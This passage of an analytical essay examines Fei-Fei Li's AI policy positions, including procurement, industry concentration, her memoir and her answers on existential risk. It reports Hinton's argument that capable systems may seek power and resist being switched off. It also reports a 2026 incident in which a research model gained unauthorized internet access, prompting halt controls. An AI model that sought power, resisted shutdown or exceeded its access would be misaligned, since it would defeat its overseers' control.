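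She was concerned with how people use a technology, and she had talked about face recognition in the same way in 2019. She told Harari and Thompson that it was "a very controversial technology these days," but she was praising a study that had used it to show that Hollywood films give men more screen time than women. Both remarks suggest that she would rather limit harmful uses than ban the technology. She did not mention the police in either remark, though, so they are weak evidence of her views on policing, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

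Her second example was credit scoring. Research had found that the tools lenders use to approve or reject loans are less accurate for low-income minority groups, because these borrowers' credit histories contain too little data. Li's remedy was high-quality, representative data. Her third concern was the privacy and security of health records, which she wanted developers to protect from the start. These two remedies can conflict, since better data about people with little credit history usually means collecting more information about them. Li did not discuss how to balance the two.

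### Buying as a way of regulating

The most original part of the testimony is about purchasing. Li argued that responsible federal procurement could set norms for AI "in a more immediate and direct way than any future regulation" that Congress might or might not pass. An agency can write a condition into its next contract, and a company that wants the contract has to meet it. She wanted vendors to disclose:

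- how their AI systems work;
- how they designed, collected and annotated their datasets;
- what risks the systems pose;
- how they will make sure that the government can evaluate their models against federal standards.

This list is more demanding than anything Li had proposed in 2018. It covers data and risks, which only the developer may know about, so its content is close to that of an upstream rule. It also resembles the disclosure duties in SB 53, which is some evidence that Li's support for that law in 2025 was not a complete change of mind. Unlike SB 53, which binds every large developer it covers, a purchasing condition binds only companies that choose to sell to the government.

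A company can turn down government work, as Google did when it gave up the Maven contract. Purchasing conditions also depend on what the government wants, and Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon widened the permitted uses of its models. Li was right that purchasing is faster than legislation, but an administration that dislikes her conditions can drop them just as quickly.

### Why concentration worried her

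Li told the senators that only "a select few industry players" had the computing power and data needed to work at the frontier of AI. As evidence, she said that "of the 32 significant industry breakthroughs" of 2022, only three came from academia and none from government labs. She misstated the statistic. Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) counts 32 significant machine learning models from industry and three more from academia, as she and Reich had correctly written in June.

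The slip hardly affects her argument, but relying on one year's count does. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists 51 notable models from industry in 2023, 15 from academia and 21 from collaborations between the two, so universities were evidently still producing notable models. But such a count gives a cheap model the same weight as a very expensive one, and Li was talking about the most expensive.

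Li saw the concentration of AI in large companies as a risk even if every company behaved well. In 2019 she and Etchemendy wrote that these companies' incentives favored "click-through" rates over benefits to society, so leaving research to them would affect which problems anyone worked on. They also feared the economic power that control of the technology would bring. In 2023 she added that the field lacked "the diverse voices of academia and government labs." Universities such as hers stood to gain from public investment, which is a reason to check her argument but not to dismiss it.

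Public computing could also help outsiders check what companies say about their products. A risk disclosure is of little use if nobody outside the company can test it, and testing a large model takes both skill and hardware. Li did not make this argument explicitly in her testimony, where she presented the NAIRR as a way for academics "to innovate and train the next generation of AI leaders." The idea has since become part of the project, whose goals now include AI "interpretability, security and trust," according to Bruch.

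Even with plenty of computing power, a researcher cannot inspect a closed model unless its owner gives access. The pilot also relies on more than 25 private partners, including major technology companies. If the firms under scrutiny donate the equipment, they have some influence over how much scrutiny they receive.

### What public research can and cannot constrain

If the concern is what a few powerful firms might do, public investment seems to place no new limits on them. Even if the NAIRR had received the full $7 billion a year and university laboratories had grown, a company could still have skipped its safety tests or released a dangerous model.

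Li's best argument for public investment is that a government needs people who understand AI in order to regulate it. She told the senators that without the ability to train AI talent, the government would lack the people "to create meaningful regulation" and to buy AI ethically. She and Reich had noted in June that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work in government, while 65% went into industry. An agency without experts has to rely on what a developer says about its model, and the outside audits that SB 1047 would later require also depended on qualified auditors.

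That is a good case for both investment and rules, but it does not show that investment can come first. Training experts takes years, during which a developer may release several generations of models, and the experts may not join the government. Li and Reich attributed industry's pull to higher salaries as well as better resources. The NAIRR would help only with resources, so some of the people it trains will end up at the companies Li wanted to counterbalance. Li did tell the senators that the country needed "a robust regulatory and procurement framework" alongside its investment, but she explained only what the procurement part should contain.

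## The memoir and the question of existential risk, late 2023 to mid-2024

Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, came out in November 2023, two months after her Senate testimony. Interviewers repeatedly asked her about existential risk around the time of its publication, and her answers are the best record of her views on it before SB 1047.

### What the memoir argues

Li began the book in 2020 as popular science. In Science Friday's *An AI Leader's Human-Centered Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a radio interview from December 1, she said she had spent a year on a first draft and shown it to Etchemendy, who told her to rewrite it. He thought that immigrants and young women lacked a voice in AI they could identify with. She rewrote the book to combine her own life story with the history of the field, making it a personal book with some views on policy.

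The first chapter, which Macmillan published online as *Pins and Needles in D.C.*, follows her to the 2018 House hearing. The one idea she had to share that day was that the motive for developing AI mattered and "must explicitly center on human benefit." She found it disturbing that so much depended on motives when facial recognition and targeted advertising were expanding. The dangers she lists are biased algorithms, widespread job displacement and surveillance. The chapter does not mention existential risk, although members of Congress raised it at the hearing.

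She also argued that harnessing AI's power "safely, fairly, and sustainably" would take "much more than science alone," including education, activism and government. She expected Washington to matter as much as "the Stanfords and Googles of the world." She wanted a broad coalition to shape AI because she believed human endeavors go best "when guided by the many, rather than the few."

That covers who should govern AI but not how, and Li admits that the way to a good future "wasn't entirely clear." Her emphasis on motive makes sense for some harms, since a company that earns money from clicks will probably build a different product from a hospital that wants fewer infections. But a law cannot require good motives, and in the chapter Li does not propose a test, a disclosure or a payment for damage, which a law can require.

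According to Digitopoly's *A Review of Fei-Fei Li's book, The Worlds I see*, Li worries in the later chapters that private AI firms neglect ethics, and she explains why the complexity of neural networks makes transparency difficult. She also concludes that the most advanced models need more resources than most university laboratories can afford. The reviewer wanted more on how firms keep technical secrets and deplete university staffs.

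### Her answers on existential risk

Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday, suggested to Li that she did not believe AI posed an existential threat. She asked to be "more nuanced." She told him that as a scholar she respected the discussion, and pointed out that her Stanford colleagues studied everything from Roman archaeology to the smallest bacteria. But "as of now," she saw more urgent risks in disinformation, job changes, bias and loss of privacy. Her comparison was polite, but it placed existential risk among subjects that merit study without requiring government action.

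She had said much the same in the Guardian in early November, where she denied calling the concern silly. *'I'm More Concerned About the Risks that are Here and Now'*, a notice of that interview from her own institute, Stanford HAI, sums up her view as "existential worries are not her priority." Also in November, MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* contrasted her with Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known scientist warning of extinction. She replied, "I absolutely respect that," but called other risks "more pressing and urgent."

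She was blunter in Fast Company's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says you can enjoy AI's benefits*, where she called the fear of a "machine-overlords scenario" overhyped. This is consistent with her other answers, because someone can respect a question and still think the public exaggerates the danger. She never estimated in these interviews how likely the worst case was or described evidence that would change her mind.

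Li's use of the word "catastrophic" can confuse readers. In McKinsey's *Dr. Fei-Fei Li sees 'worlds' of possibilities in a multidisciplinary approach*, an interview about the memoir, she called some current social issues "catastrophic risks," citing disinformation's impact on democracy, jobs, bias, privacy infringement and weaponization. Under the definition of catastrophic risk that California later adopted in SB 53, a biased loan program would not normally count, but weaponization could. Weaponization is also the example closest to what people worried about extinction have in mind, so her distinction between present and extreme harms was never entirely clear.

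She told McKinsey that the lack of public investment in AI was an even more urgent issue, and that many people did not see it as a risk. She had been seeking more public investment through the NAIRR.

### Hinton in Toronto

Hinton's graduate students had built AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. He left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about AI's dangers. He and Li appeared together in Toronto that year, on October 4 according to Stanford HAI's *Geoffrey Hinton in Conversation with Fei-Fei Li* (2023). The host, Radical Ventures, said it was the first time they had shared a stage. Radical Ventures is a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and Li was a scientific partner there.

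According to the Ottawa Business Journal, Hinton argued that a capable system pursuing a goal will create subgoals, which are steps that make the main goal easier to reach. One "very obvious subgoal" is to get more power, since control helps with almost anything. For example, a system told to keep a factory running could do so more reliably if nobody could cut its budget or switch it off. Hinton argued that if things much more intelligent than people want control, "they will" get it. He concluded that people have to work out how to stop such systems from ever wanting control.

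Li described a different alarm, saying she had grown "personally anxious" around 2018, when the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal information of about 87 million Facebook users. The episode made her realize that "we've got so many catastrophic risks and we need to get on this." In the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk about responsible AI*, she describes her mood as "a sense of urgency of responsibility" rather than "delusional optimism."

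Li and Hinton were both worried, but her example was of people misusing data and his was of machines acting against people. Neither account of the evening includes a reply from Li to his argument about power. Three weeks later, Hinton told an audience at the University of Toronto, "My guess is that they will take over." Li's interviews contain four arguments that could answer him.

### AI as a tool

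Li made the first argument most clearly in a spring 2024 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*. She said tools "don't have independent values," so people must develop and govern AI responsibly. When she felt low about the future, it was "because of people, not because of this technology." On this view, preventing harm means governing the people who make and use AI.

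The argument is useful against companies that blame their software. If a bank's program unfairly turns down loan applicants, the bank is responsible because it chose to use the program. But the argument does not rule out loss of control, because something without values can still escape control. Fire, which Li compared with AI on Science Friday, can burn down a house by accident.

Hinton's argument assumes only that people give a system a goal and that the system is clever enough to see that power would help achieve it, so it does not depend on machines having values of their own either. As Li explained in the same radio interview, people choose the objective and an algorithm tunes the network to meet it. Nobody writes the resulting rules, so nobody can be sure what the finished network will do in a new situation.

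Hinton's argument also has a gap. A system will not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. Whether it does depends on how developers train it and what they let it do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a 2026 event that is relevant but does not settle the matter. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

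Nobody takes such precautions with an ordinary tool, which counts against Li's comparison. But OpenAI's staff stopped the work and changed their methods, as Li would expect responsible people to do. The incident shows that keeping control takes deliberate technical work, which the tool argument does not address. It does not prove that the model wanted power.

### Present harms first

Li told Flatow that there was an "imbalance" between discussion of existential risk and discussion of social risks, and that she felt responsible for talking about the social ones. She seems to have reasoned that attention is scarce and that harms already affecting everyday people should come first. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, published much the same argument on the day of the Toronto event, calling existential fear "a distraction" from protecting sensitive data, reducing bias and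 misinformation, and keeping humans in the loop.

This is a reasonable account of how Li should spend her own time, since she knew a lot about bias and health care and Hinton was already warning about extinction. It is weaker as advice to a government, which can work on several problems at once and has to start early on the slow ones. If Hinton is right that nobody knows how to stop a very intelligent system from wanting control, the research could take many years, and a government that waited until the danger was pressing would start too late.

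The argument also relies on the assumption that concern about one kind of risk drives out concern about the other. Hinton is a counterexample, since his list of dangers included bias, joblessness, fake news and "battle robots." Some policies also address both kinds of risk. An independent laboratory that can test a model for bias could use many of the same staff and computers to test whether the model deceives its operators.

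### The limits of current systems

In Fast Company, Li called AI "very limited in what it can do compared to humans." Her research uses a survey of how Americans spend their time, which covers thousands of tasks, including paid work, chores and leisure. She doubted that anyone could turn on a language model, leave the room and come back to a finished product. She suggested that language models were "like a glorified calculator," but immediately added that this might not be the best analogy.

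That was a fair description of most work with AI in 2023, but it is much less accurate now for work done on a computer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for its latest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An agent that completes a paid project is doing roughly what Li doubted, even if it still fails more often than it succeeds.

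Li's doubts about the "wild claims" of biological catastrophe she had mentioned to the Senate have more support, at least for beginners and mid-2025 models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The trial did not test trained biologists, and companies have since released much stronger models.

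Even where Li was right about current systems, her argument is weak because Hinton was talking about future ones. He stressed that digital systems can instantly share what they learn, and he thought this could one day lead to superior intelligence. People have to teach one another slowly. Li herself expected quick progress. She told Flatow that AI had reached an inflection point and that language models were "getting more and more incredible," so her "as of now" was an important qualification.

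### Fear and agency

Li's most original argument is about what fear does to people. "My greatest fear is that we lose agency," she told Fast Company, and she warned that without better public education the machine-overlords scenario "could become a self-fulfilling prophecy." She did not explain how. Presumably, people who think machines are bound to take over will stop trying to influence AI, leaving a few companies to make the decisions for them.

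This may be true, but Li offered no evidence for it, and fear can also make people act. After the Toronto event, Steve Engels, who teaches computer science at the university, said Hinton's appeal for more research on reducing AI's risks had resonated with students. One student said the conversation had helped convince her to pursue another degree. These accounts are anecdotal and come from people who had chosen to attend or watch, but they are some evidence against the idea that warnings mainly make people give up.

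Whether a warning discourages people also doesn't affect whether it is true. The argument is a good reason to tell people what they can do about a danger, but not to play the danger down. Hinton did at least ask for research.

### Her answers in 2025 and 2026

Li has mostly kept this framing. In 2025 she told Ferriss, in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI*, that she was a "pragmatic optimist" who did not believe in either extreme. That December, in *"I believe in humanity, not AI," Fei-Fei Li Tells NextFin Founder*, Zhao (2025) asked her about Hinton's warnings. She again called AI a tool and said that she most feared "human surrender." But she also said that "before it becomes uncontrollable, it is still a human tool," and that people have a responsibility to keep it controllable. That goes a little further than her answers of 2023, because it treats loss of control as possible.

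By August 2026 Li was more critical of the people giving the warnings. *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), a Chinese account of her interview with Bloomberg, reports her saying that Silicon Valley's stories of human extinction and of AGI ruling over people were distracting from real policy work. It also reports a different view from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason for public fear and thought the industry deserved more criticism for failing to deliver the benefits it had promised.

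Her tone on weapons has changed more. In November 2026 she said it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that the military would not use AI (Gioino, 2026, *'Godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li once said weaponizing AI went against her*). She could believe this and still consider weaponization a catastrophic risk, but she no longer spoke of it as a matter of principle. She co-founded World Labs in 2024, and the chipmaker AMD bought it in 2026 for $8.2 billion and made her its chief scientist. A financial interest of that size is a reason to check her arguments about regulation carefully, though most of them predate the company.

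### What she said about regulation

Li doubted warnings of extinction, but she supported regulation. She told McKinsey that guardrails were "very urgent." She wanted public education first, then norms within each organization, and finally laws, because "we also need those kind of legal guardrails." In Fast Company she imagined policy swinging between a complete ban on AI and letting it "go wild and organic," and said that the second "would be even worse." Taken literally, this means she preferred a ban to no rules, but she wanted neither and said she would be concerned about any advocate who leaned to one extreme.

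She was less definite about what the laws should contain. On Science Friday she said she expected guardrails to vary by field, such as health care or finance, and to include checks for problems like bias. In Issues in Science and Technology she added education and manufacturing to those fields. Speaking of policy, she stressed, "I don't mean regulation exclusively." She said policy could also provide incentives and resources, and again gave the NAIRR as her example. She did not specify an agency, a penalty or a threshold in any of these answers.

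Setting rules by field has an advantage, because a hospital regulator already knows which mistakes are dangerous in a hospital. Such rules, like Li's 2018 licensing proposal, fit general-purpose models less well. If a model gives bad advice to patients, borrowers and students, three regulators may each have to discover the same flaw, and only the developer can correct it in the model itself.

Li's favorite comparison for AI was medicine, which suggests oversight of the developer. She told Fast Company that she did not know how Tylenol works but trusted it, and that public education about medicines includes what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. In Issues in Science and Technology, she said the public trusts ibuprofen because public and private bodies have studied, evaluated and standardized its use, and she wanted the public sector to "play that evaluative role in AI." She said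 Stanford HAI was already comparing language models but did not have enough resources to do it well.

Li's comparison to the FDA, like the precedents she cited in 2018, supports stronger regulation than she asked for, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market. A university that compares language models can embarrass a developer, but it cannot demand test results or delay a release. Li did not say whether she wanted a public evaluator of AI to have those powers.

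In the Guardian she asked whether governments should regulate the writing of code or its use, and left the question open. The argument over SB 1047 would largely be about this choice between upstream and downstream regulation. Her preference for separate rules for each field suggests regulating use, while her comparison with medicines suggests regulating development as well. The choice matters most for models that no customer has used yet. No customer had used OpenAI's research model when it gained internet access, so a rule about use in hospitals or banks would not have applied to it.
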